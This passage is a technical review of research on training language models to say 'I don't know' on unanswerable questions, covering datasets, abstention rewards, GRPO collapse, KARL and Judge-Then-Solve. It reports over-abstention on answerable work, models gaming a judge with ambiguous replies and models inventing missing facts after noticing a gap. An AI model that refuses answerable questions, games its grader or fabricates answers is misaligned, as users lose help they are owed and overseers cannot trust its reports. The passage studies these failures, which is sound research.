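The learned abstention seems to transfer to UMWP. About two thirds of UMWP's answerable problems come from GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B still solved 88% of the GSM8K test after training, so it abstained on at most 12% of those answerable problems. It abstained on 81% of UMWP's unanswerable problems, a difference that would be very unlikely if it were abstaining indiscriminately. However, SUM takes its five kinds of edit from UMWP, so this result is weak evidence that the model would abstain on problems that are unanswerable for other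 reasons.

The evidence for transfer to factual questions is much weaker. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, such as where all the aliens are. But all five of Shi and colleagues' accuracy tests are mathematical, so they included no answerable factual questions. Outside mathematics, the model might therefore abstain whether or not a question can be answered.

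Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the values a language model computes internally, to detect unanswerable questions. They then used the probes to decide when models should abstain on types of question the probes had not been trained on. The two models they analysed most closely abstained on 94–99% of maths problems, although only half were unanswerable, and on none of the questions from a reading test. The probes usually still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance, so the signal carried over to the new types of question even though the cutoff for abstaining did not.

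The reminder about "I don't know" raises a similar doubt, because it accompanied every prompt and users rarely add one. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of abstention training and concluded that it mainly strengthened abstention when the prompt called for it.

### Cutting a link in a tree

An edited contest problem may still have an answer, and checking it takes an expert. Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, avoids this by generating problems from scratch so that their structure is known. Here is one of the problems, slightly reworded:

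- A burger costs $14.
- **Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers.**
- Three pies cost $12 less than three burgers.
- A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs.
- How much does a BLT sandwich cost?

Two burgers cost $28, so three eggs cost $24 and the sandwich costs $11. The pies are a distraction. To make the problem unanswerable, the program deletes the sentence in bold. The price of the burger then reveals nothing about the eggs, and all that remains is

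sandwich = 3 × egg − 13.

An $8 egg gives an $11 sandwich, as before, and a $9 egg gives a $14 one.

The program builds the tree before it writes any sentences. Each item is a point on the tree, and each link is an equation between the prices of two items, except that a link to the root gives an item's price directly. Exactly one path leads from the root to the item in the question. Cutting any link on that path leaves a group of items with one more unknown price than it has equations, so the problem cannot have a unique answer, and no person or model needs to check this. The program can also make any number of problems and control their difficulty by lengthening the path, adding distractions or moving the cut.

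Ouyang built TreeCut to test models, and the results depended on these choices. GPT-4o invented an answer to 12% of the cut problems when the path had two links and to 64% when it had eight. It solved 84% of the intact eight-link problems, so it could usually do the arithmetic. It invented answers more often when the cut was near the middle of the path than when it was near either end.

o3-mini did worst on the *shortest* problems, where it invented answers 44% of the time. In all 20 of the failures that Ouyang examined, it had assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one case the prompt gave the price of lasagna at another restaurant as $6, and o3-mini used its assumption about pizza to conclude that lasagna cost $11. Six worked examples in the prompt, three of them unanswerable, cut its failure rate on these problems to 3%. They did not help the other five models consistently.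 This suggests that o3-mini could already see the gap but took guessing to be part of the exercise.

### Edited problems that can still be solved

TreeCut's guarantee is valuable because wrong labels directly harm training. Shi and colleagues give an example of a successful edit in which the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and the question is "What is the previous angle?" They classify it as asking about something absent, but a reader could easily take "the previous angle" to mean the angle just mentioned, which is 22.5 degrees. A model gets 0 for working this out and 1 for writing "I don't know".

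A 10% mix contains about 4,000 problems labelled unanswerable. If the error rate in the sample of 300 holds for the whole set, about 500 of them are faulty. Some of these may be broken in a trivial way rather than solvable. The solvable ones train the model to abstain on problems it should answer, probably hard ones most of all, because o3-mini checked its edits only by trying to solve them, and this check can't distinguish a problem that is too hard for o3-mini from one that has no answer.

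Better checks reduce the error but don't remove it. Tong and colleagues had a language model filter their training problems, then compared its decisions with human labels on 556 candidates. About 6% of the problems it passed as unanswerable had an answer. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) inserts a planned contradiction into each problem and shows the plan to the model that verifies it. The verifier therefore doesn't have to find the flaw unaided, but it may agree too readily that the flaw is there.

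People also write supposedly unanswerable questions that can be answered. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write questions that could not be answered from a given paragraph, and found that 7 out of 100 sampled questions were answerable. *AbstentionBench* dropped one dataset because many of its questions remained answerable with the context removed.

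### Wording that gives the edit away

Correctly labelled problems can still be bad training data if their wording reveals the label. A model can reject a problem that ends in "How?" without doing any mathematics, and it could learn to abstain whenever it sees "some" or "more than". It could also learn to recognise o3-mini's style. In the clock problem, o3-mini rephrased the whole sentence, while the answerable problems in training kept their original wording.

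In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same systems on unanswerable reading questions from three sources. Their best system scored 68% when people wrote the questions, 83% when a program paired questions with the wrong paragraphs, and 90% when a program swapped names, numbers and antonyms. Those systems and methods are crude by current standards, but a high score on machine-made questions can still mean that the questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable.

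Kamiński and colleagues tested whether wording alone could identify the unanswerable questions in the newer datasets. Their classifier uses only how often each word appears in a question. They measured how often it ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one, so guessing scores 50%. It scored 94% on SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and are worded differently. This is another reason to distrust SelfAware as evidence that a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge.

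On SUM the word classifier scored only 24%, far below guessing, probably because the problems come in pairs. After training on one version of a problem about Suzanne's race, the classifier will tend to give the other version the same label, which is wrong. The result rules out any strong difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of problem, but the pairing could hide a weak one, and word counts cannot detect odd phrasing.

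There is some better evidence that the datasets share more than their wording. Probes trained to detect unanswerable problems in SUM also worked on UMWP, and vice versa, scoring 77–97% across six models. On UMWP, the word classifier trailed the probes by at least 44 points, so it was close to guessing at best.

TreeCut's labels are always right, but it also has a giveaway. Every intact problem has as many statements as items, and every cut problem has one statement fewer, so a model trained on them could get a perfect score by counting statements and items. A model that did this would wrongly abstain if someone added "a muffin costs $2 more than a cookie" to the original problem. There would then be six items and five statements, but the sandwich would still cost $11. Tong and colleagues later found that training on TreeCut-style problems helped much less on their own test than training on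 SUM, as one would expect if models learn something this narrow.

Both giveaways are fairly easy to fix. For TreeCut, the program could add unrelated items with no fixed price to some of the answerable problems. For SUM, o3-mini could also rephrase the answerable problems, without removing anything, so its style would no longer predict the label. Shi and colleagues do not report such a control.

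## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

A student who can't answer an exam question loses nothing by guessing if wrong answers and blanks both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are always in this position. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded each response as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers competing on these benchmarks have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect extra hallucination tests to help little while the main benchmarks keep this scoring.

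Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards creates the same incentive. One remedy is to mix in unanswerable problems. Another is to deduct points for wrong answers on every question, which requires choosing how many to deduct.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when

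p > L / (1 + L).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. Olivia's contest awarded 5 points for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one, so if a blank scored zero, the threshold was 2/7, or about 29%.

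Some researchers change the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty. In general, the threshold is the difference in reward between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the difference between being right and being wrong. If the reward is 0.3 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, the threshold is 1.3/2, or 65%.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each benchmark question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. If the instructions don't state a threshold, a model that guesses often will outscore one that abstains often when penalties are small, but not when they are large. A model that could follow a stated threshold might do well in both cases.

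In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". On grade-school maths problems, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty, although with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. By contrast, Li and Gu's two-sentence instruction about insufficient information made Qwen3-8B abstain much more often on unanswerable questions. The models and tests differ, but it may be easier to prompt a model to look for missing information in a question than to doubt its own answer.

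### What changes when a fact is missing

The threshold assumes that a right answer exists. When a necessary fact is missing, no definite answer can be right. If Olivia's contest problem omits the scoring rule, answering "seven" always loses L points, so abstaining is better for any penalty above zero. But the model may have difficulty recognising that the rule is missing. A model that remembers the 2002 problem and is 95% sure of seven will answer under any penalty below 19.

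Let m be the model's estimate of the probability that a fact is missing, and let a be its chance of solving the problem if nothing is missing. Its chance of being right is then (1 − m)a. For an easy problem with a = 95%, the model should abstain once m exceeds 47% if the penalty L is 1, 21% if L is 3, and 5% if L is 9. A larger penalty therefore makes the model abstain at a lower m. It will catch more incomplete prompts but also reject more complete ones, and the penalty alone doesn't help it tell them apart.

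A flat reward for abstaining also gives "I don't know" the same reward whether the prompt lacks a fact or the model lacks the knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that models often confuse these situations, and a flat reward does not discourage this. Synthetic Unanswerable Math discourages it by rewarding abstention only on the problems labelled unanswerable.

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity out of their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones. The reply may be correct under one reading, so the prompt and reply alone do not reveal an error. Most experiments on the size of the reward avoid this problem by using complete questions with known answers. These experiments test missing knowledge or ability, not missing context, but they show how a reward for abstaining can go wrong.

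### Penalties from 0 to 20

Mohamadi and colleagues' training method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In each puzzle, the model has to work out which of five to seven people are knights and which are knaves. Every puzzle contains enough information to solve it, so this experiment tests reasoning ability.

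They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. These are the results for five of them:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed | Share of the model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | none given |

With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 20% of the puzzles and solved 77.5%, compared with 85% for the model trained without a penalty. With penalties from 1 to 5, the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

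When trained with a penalty of 20 for each mistake, the model abstained on every puzzle, which scores 0. This was a failure of the training, because the same small model could learn a much better policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 10 and graded it with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle.

The length limit may have contributed. At the start of training, about 40% of responses exceeded 4,096 tokens, and each lost one and a half times the penalty, or 30 points when the penalty was 20. A short "I don't know" avoids that loss. The model trained with a penalty of 10 also nearly collapsed. Around step 80 it abstained on at least 90% of even the easy puzzles, but it later settled at about 10%.

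When a model abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking it again until it answered. With up to 64 attempts, the model trained with a penalty of 1 went from solving 77.5% of the puzzles to 92.5%. Retrying would be a bad idea for an underspecified prompt like Olivia's incomplete contest, because no new information arrives between attempts and each one gives the model another chance to invent a scoring rule.

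### One reward, two models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. These questions also have no missing context, so they test medical knowledge.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed | Granite 3.3 2B abstains | Qwen3 4B abstains |
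|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a reward of −0.5 there is no reason to abstain, and neither model did so. Granite's abstention jumped sharply between rewards of −0.25 and 0, as the threshold passed the model's average accuracy before training, which was 47%. Qwen's accuracy before training was 68%, above the highest threshold, and its abstention rose more gradually.

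Average accuracy should not decide the matter, though. A model that could judge its chances on each question would keep answering the ones it knew, but Granite ended up abstaining on all of them. Although the percentages are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions, a change from never abstaining to always abstaining is far too large to be noise.

At the highest reward for abstaining, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers also fell by 17 points, from 65% to 48%. Jha and colleagues present the Qwen results as a reduction in hallucination. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, however, the trained model scores no better than the untrained one.

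They then tried Granite on open-ended maths problems. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of them, even though it was prompted to write "I don't know" unless it was certain. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention for training to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%, and never abstained.

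To get more abstentions, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the maths problems but solved only 35%. Random replacement teaches the model to use the phrase but not when to use it. Replacing only the answers that the model got wrong gave worse results, with 21% solved and 44% abstentions. Jha and colleagues suspect that this version contained too many abstentions, around 60%, for the model to recover from.

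A model's starting point can matter more than the reward. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent, a model that looks up evidence in Wikipedia over several steps. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and a refusal earned a fixed amount. When that amount was 0.05, refusing should have been the better choice only on questions where the agent had less than a 5% chance of success. Yet an agent that had not first learned to search by imitation refused 99.9% of the questions. A successful search takes several correct steps, while refusing takes one, so the agent would discover refusing first. When the agent began by imitating 5,000 searches from a stronger model, it refused 24% of the questions with a refusal reward of 0.2, and only 44% with a reward of 0.8.

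Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed amount with one that depends on the question. They measured the rate s at which an earlier version of the agent answered each question correctly, and set the basic reward for refusing to 1 − s^0.2. This gives 0.13 for a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Training also lowered the reward when the agent refused more often than expected and raised it when the agent refused less often. The agent trained with these rewards after imitation training refused 19% of the questions. Right answers fell from 55% with no reward for refusing to 53%, while wrong answers fell from 44% to 28%. This is a far better trade-off than Jha and colleagues' Qwen model achieved.

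### How a group of eight collapses

GRPO adjusts a model according to each response's *advantage*. It calculates this by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO produces eight responses to a hard question, six of them wrong (−1 each) and two of them abstentions (0 each). The average reward is −0.75. The advantages are about +1.73 for each abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer, so abstention becomes more likely. If wrong answers scored −20 instead of −1, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They would also be the same if wrong answers scored −1 and abstentions scored −0.99. In a group with only wrong answers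 and abstentions, GRPO reinforces abstention whenever it scores higher than a wrong answer, however small the difference.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the result the "abstention trap". They sampled a group of eight responses to each question from two open models. Only groups that mixed abstentions with other responses could affect abstention, and most of these contained no right answers. Early in training, such groups push the model towards abstaining before its answers can improve, and it then also abstains on questions it could have answered.

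Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all get the same reward, so each has an advantage of zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same loss of signal under right-or-wrong scoring, when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong. The abstaining model is worse off because it no longer produces answers that could get a higher reward than abstaining. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

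When a prompt lacks a necessary fact, the push towards abstention is correct. But a hard question with complete context can produce the same group of responses. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 43% of cases.

### KARL's changing reward

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, bases each response's reward on how the group of eight responses did. If at least one response is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, so right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

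On its own, this reward would still reinforce abstention on the many questions that the model initially gets wrong, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, which gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions, so a group without a right answer has no effect on training. The other half use the changing reward, so that the model keeps abstaining on some questions. In the second stage, every question uses the changing reward.

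Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real web searches. These test what the model knows, and a missing detail from the user is not the issue. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 6% | 55% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56% | 0% | 44% |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 35% | 54% | 12% |
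| KARL | 43% | 41% | 17% |

KARL reduces hallucination and improves accuracy, as the paper reports, when compared with the untrained model. But training with a right-or-wrong reward produced 14 points more right answers than KARL, so abstention still meant losing a substantial number of them. Compared with the fixed reward, KARL gives about 8 points more right answers and 5 points more wrong ones, so the fixed reward is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

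The first stage needs the mixture. When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong scoring there, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions to reward. Reducing the group size from eight responses to four made more of the questions within the model's reach look impossible, and abstention rose from 41% to 57%.

When the judge model decided whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention, training encouraged ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they included the correct answer and as an abstention if they did not. Gao and colleagues therefore used a program to look for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and sent only replies without them to the judge.

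KARL would reward abstention on an underspecified prompt, since none of the eight responses could be right. It would give the same reward for abstaining on a complete question that the model failed eight times. Without a label for missing information, the reward doesn't indicate whether the answers failed because the prompt was incomplete or because the model couldn't solve the question.

### When the average reward looks healthy

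Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions this penalty does not pull a model back from constant abstention. If p is now the probability that the model attempts an answer, the reward and the KL penalty both act on that decision through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Both effects therefore weaken as the model stops answering.

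The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average. The model must also use the same internal signal to decide about many questions, so that its failures on hard questions can suppress its answers to easy ones. Adding prompts with missing facts makes the first condition easier to meet. If 30% of the prompts lacked a fact, a model that solves 60% of complete problems would be right only 42% of the time, and answering everything would lose points under a penalty of 1.

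The collapse is easy to miss if a developer watches only the average reward, which rises steadily towards zero as the model makes fewer mistakes. The over-abstention rate would reveal the problem at once.

Che and colleagues tested their theory on trivia questions, which again concern missing knowledge. They used 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could usually answer and trained it on a mixture designed to meet the conditions for collapse. Within ten steps, the median probability that it would attempt an answer fell from 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the facts. It kept answering in a comparison run without the reward signal from the difficult questions. In a single run, a larger 7B model also collapsed within ten steps but began answering again after more than 6,000.

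These runs did not use GRPO and forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they don't show that free-form refusals collapse in the same way. Che and colleagues show mathematically that under GRPO, when one response in a group of eight is an answer and the others are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √7 (about 2.6) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set a penalty of 3 so that it would answer only above 75%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a GRPO variant that does not divide by the spread of the rewards, which may help explain why their different penalties produced such different models.

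Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold and replaces the low-confidence answers with abstentions. The reward for each response is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it can also reward getting worse. A model with a 40% chance of being right that reports 40% confidence would average 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports zero would earn a full point. Adding 2 points for a right answer raises the first model's average to 1.56 and leaves the second at 1.

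With this reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to around 80%. The confidence came from the model's internal values, so the experiment does not show that the model can state its confidence reliably in words. Oddly, when facts are missing, as in Olivia's incomplete contest, the method would require the model to write an answer during training and then attach a low confidence to it. A threshold could turn that answer into "I don't know", but not into a request for the scoring rule.

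### Closer to missing context

Zhang and colleagues study a setting closer to missing context, because a search can fail to find the evidence that an answer needs. They also mixed unanswerable questions into training, and the effect again depended on whether the model had first been trained by imitation. Without that initial imitation, a 30% mix raised refusals on the ordinary test questions from under 1% to 52% and cut accuracy from 47% to 31%. With it, the same mix produced only 2% refusals. Shi and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a 50% mix of unanswerable maths with hardly any loss of accuracy, so a proportion that works for maths may not suit an agent that searches.

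*TIAR* tests more directly whether training on missing knowledge carries over to missing context. It trains models on 656 factual questions, many of them beyond the models' knowledge, and tests them on AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified prompts. The method calculates the usual GRPO advantages from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2c to the advantage of each abstention, where c is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. This adjustment ranges from 1 when every attempt failed to −1 when every attempt succeeded. Because it is made after the advantages are calculated, those of right and wrong answers don't change. A version that adjusted the reward instead gave rare right answers less credit on hard questions and lost 0.76 points of accuracy.

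Among the training methods compared, TIAR had the highest F1 for abstention on underspecified context with Qwen3-8B, but not with Llama 3.1 8B. In a single training run, it beat the fixed reward on only 17 of the benchmark's 31 datasets, so there is little evidence yet that a more refined reward for missing knowledge helps a model detect when a fact is missing from its context.

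## Judging answerability before solving

Most of the rewards discussed so far score only the final reply. But a reasoning model first generates hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it may detect that a number is missing and then make one up anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Renjie Gu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes Judge-Then-Solve, which trains a model to judge whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it, and to stop immediately if it isn't.

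### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues use three measures on incomplete prompts:

- the detection rate, the share of prompts on which the reasoning notes that something is missing
- the overall abstention rate, the share on which the final reply abstains
- abstention at detection, the share of the noticed gaps that end in abstention

A judge model assigns the labels for the first two measures, and it agreed with human annotators on about 96% of responses. Gu and colleagues calculate the third measure by dividing the second by the first, because a hand check of 200 abstentions found that the tested model had detected the gap every time.

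The tests covered two open reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Out of every 100 incomplete prompts, DeepSeek detected missing information in 45 and abstained on 19, so it abstained in 41% of the cases where it detected the problem. Qwen3 detected missing information in 53 and abstained on 21, or 40%.

A model counts as noticing here even if it only mentions in passing that "the total isn't given" and then decides that the question must have meant something else. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, by Yi Liu and three colleagues (August 2025), better shows how close such models come to abstaining. On Synthetic Unanswerable Math, Qwen3-8B abstained on 47% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 17% and reached the length limit without a conclusion on the other 36%. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning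 of five models at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had never reached a conclusion, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted.

The interrupted models were also asked why the question was unanswerable, and their explanations were often correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request reveals that something is wrong with the question.

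Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for the same gap inside seven open models. They trained two probes on each model's internal values, one to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and the other to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. The first scored 0.66–0.87 and the second 0.83–0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. The two probes relied on clearly different patterns. When models invented answers instead of abstaining, the pattern linked to the response changed more than the one linked to actual solvability.

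These results support the idea that a model can hold information about a gap without using it. They don't show that the model "knows" the problem is unsolvable, since the researchers trained the probe on the correct labels. A score of 0.66 also means that the model may not have encoded many of the gaps at all.

### The judgement block

Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to begin its reasoning with a short block that lists the given information and the question, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and ends with a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The question is how many slices are left, and the model notes in the block that the prompt never gives the total number of slices. After a verdict of "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning immediately and reply that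 the question cannot be answered, explaining why. After "answerable", it solves the problem as usual.

Models don't write such blocks unprompted, so training starts with imitating 1,091 example responses that GPT-5.2 wrote in the required format. Gu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 in advance whether each question was answerable and gave it the correct answer if there was one. Its verdicts should therefore be reliable, but it already knew when a fact was missing and pointed this out in a sentence or two, so the examples don't show how to discover a gap that is hard to see.

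### Four rewards added together

Next comes reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 if the response follows the required structure, otherwise 0.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the reply matches the verdict, otherwise 0. An "unanswerable" verdict must lead to abstention and an "answerable" one to an answer, right or wrong.
- **Task:** On an incomplete prompt, 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. On an answerable question, 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. This part counts only if the response has earned both the format and consistency points.
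- **Length:** between −0.1 and 0.1, and only for failures. Shorter responses score higher among those that answered an incomplete prompt, and longer ones score higher among those that failed an answerable question.

The task part determines when answering pays. Let s be the probability that a question is answerable, and c the chance that the model would then solve it. Answering earns sc on average. Abstaining earns 1 if the question is incomplete and −1 if it is answerable, which averages (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. Answering is better when sc > 1 − 2s, or

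s > 1 / (2 + c).

For c = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.34, so the model should answer unless it is at least 66% sure that something is missing. The format and consistency points don't change this, because the model can earn both whichever way it decides.

The Judge-Then-Solve reward is much better at separating missing facts from hard problems than the one in Synthetic Unanswerable Math, which gives 0 instead of −1 for abstaining on an answerable problem. With the Synthetic Unanswerable Math reward, the threshold is 1/(1 + c), so on a problem the model would solve one time in ten, it should abstain unless it is 91% sure the problem is complete. Under Judge-Then-Solve, it only has to be 48% sure, and if it is certain that nothing is missing, guessing earns more than abstaining even when the guess has no chance of being right.

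Adding up the format, consistency and task parts gives these totals:

| What the model does | Incomplete prompt | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Says "unanswerable" and abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Says "answerable" and answers | 2 | 3 if right, 2 if wrong |
| Says "answerable", then abstains | 1 | 1 |
| Says "unanswerable", then answers | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows that the reward discourages a model from correcting a mistaken verdict. Suppose a model judges an incomplete prompt to be answerable, then discovers the gap halfway through the solution and says so. It loses the consistency point, and with it the task point, so it earns 1. It would have earned 2 by inventing the missing fact.

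Conditional answers also score badly. If the pizza has N slices, 5N/12 − 2 are left, which is three out of 12 or eight out of 24. The judge used in training must treat a "formula with variables" as an answer, so this formula would score no higher than an invented number.

The length part of the reward is small, but it can still affect training because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. If all eight responses to an incomplete prompt say "answerable" and invent a number, their rewards differ only because of length, and training makes the shortest responses more likely. Gu and colleagues intend the length reward to stop the model from deliberating after it has noticed a gap, but the reward applies equally to a model that never noticed one.

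### Results for two models

Training used the missing-premise problems of Fan and colleagues. The tests combined held-out problems from that set with four parts of *AbstentionBench*, covering history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. Plain reinforcement learning used only the task reward. The prompting method gave the untrained model an instruction to check that it had all the necessary information and to say if any was missing. Each table cell gives the DeepSeek result first, then the Qwen result.

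| Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answerable questions attempted | Attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% / 53% | 19% / 21% | 100% / 100% | 92% / 98% |
| Prompting | 57% / 73% | 53% / 66% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 94% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 65% / 69% | 53% / 64% | 99% / 99% | 90% / 96% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 89% / 73% | 89% / 72% | 92% / 95% | 87% / 93% |

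With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. This is the paper's main result, but the format guarantees much of it, because the model has to stop once its verdict is "unanswerable". The abstention rate is more informative, and it rose far more for DeepSeek than for Qwen.

Prompting did about as well as plain reinforcement learning. Both methods brought DeepSeek to 52.7%, and for Qwen prompting was two points ahead. Xiros and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They added a sentence allowing the model to call a problem unsolvable and tested Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google. On 35% of unsolvable problems, the output of the probe that predicts the model's response changed while that of the probe for solvability did not. The reverse happened on only 7%. The added sentence seems to have mainly affected the model's response, not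 its internal representation of solvability. If much of the abstention problem is in how models respond, an instruction can fix much of it without training.

In a follow-up, *More Capable, Less Faithful*, the same group (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) found a similar effect. They measured how often the solvability probe agreed with the written verdict on unsolvable problems. In English, the added sentence raised agreement from 27% to 76% for Gemma and from 51% to 80% for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement rose only from 40% to 51%, so a prompt may help weaker models less.

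Gu and colleagues call the effect of Judge-Then-Solve on answerable questions mild, since the correct rate fell by five points for DeepSeek and four for Qwen. The real drop is probably about twice as large, because their evaluation excludes abstentions before judging correctness. In one intermediate version, Qwen attempted 77% of the answerable questions but had a correct rate of 89%, which would be impossible if the rate covered all of them. Multiplying the last two columns of the table gives the share of answerable questions each model solved, which fell from 92% to 80% for DeepSeek and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen.

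Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many prompts are incomplete. If 100 of 1,000 prompts lacked a fact, DeepSeek trained with Judge-Then-Solve would correctly abstain on 36 more of them than with prompting, but would solve about 77 fewer of the other 900. Qwen would gain about seven correct abstentions and lose about 40 solutions. To justify these losses, an invented answer would have to do as much harm as two lost solutions for DeepSeek and six for Qwen. That is plausible in medicine, which Gu and colleagues have in mind, but probably not in homework help.

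The gains may not all come from the judgement block, because the full method also includes the imitation stage and the length reward. Gu and colleagues trained DeepSeek and Qwen with both of these but without the block. DeepSeek then abstained on only 61% of incomplete prompts, so the block apparently made a large difference for that model. Qwen abstained on 69%, just three points less than with the block, and detected more gaps (78%, compared with 73% with the block). Both models still attempted about 98% of answerable questions without the block.

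Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once and repeated only the sampling of test responses, so a difference of three points between two trained models could easily be chance. DeepSeek's 27 points are less likely to be. The paper also gives two figures for how many gaps Qwen noticed after plain reinforcement learning, 69% in the results table and 78% in the text. With the higher figure, Qwen abstained on 82% of the gaps it noticed instead of 92%, so plain training would leave a larger difference between noticing and abstaining.

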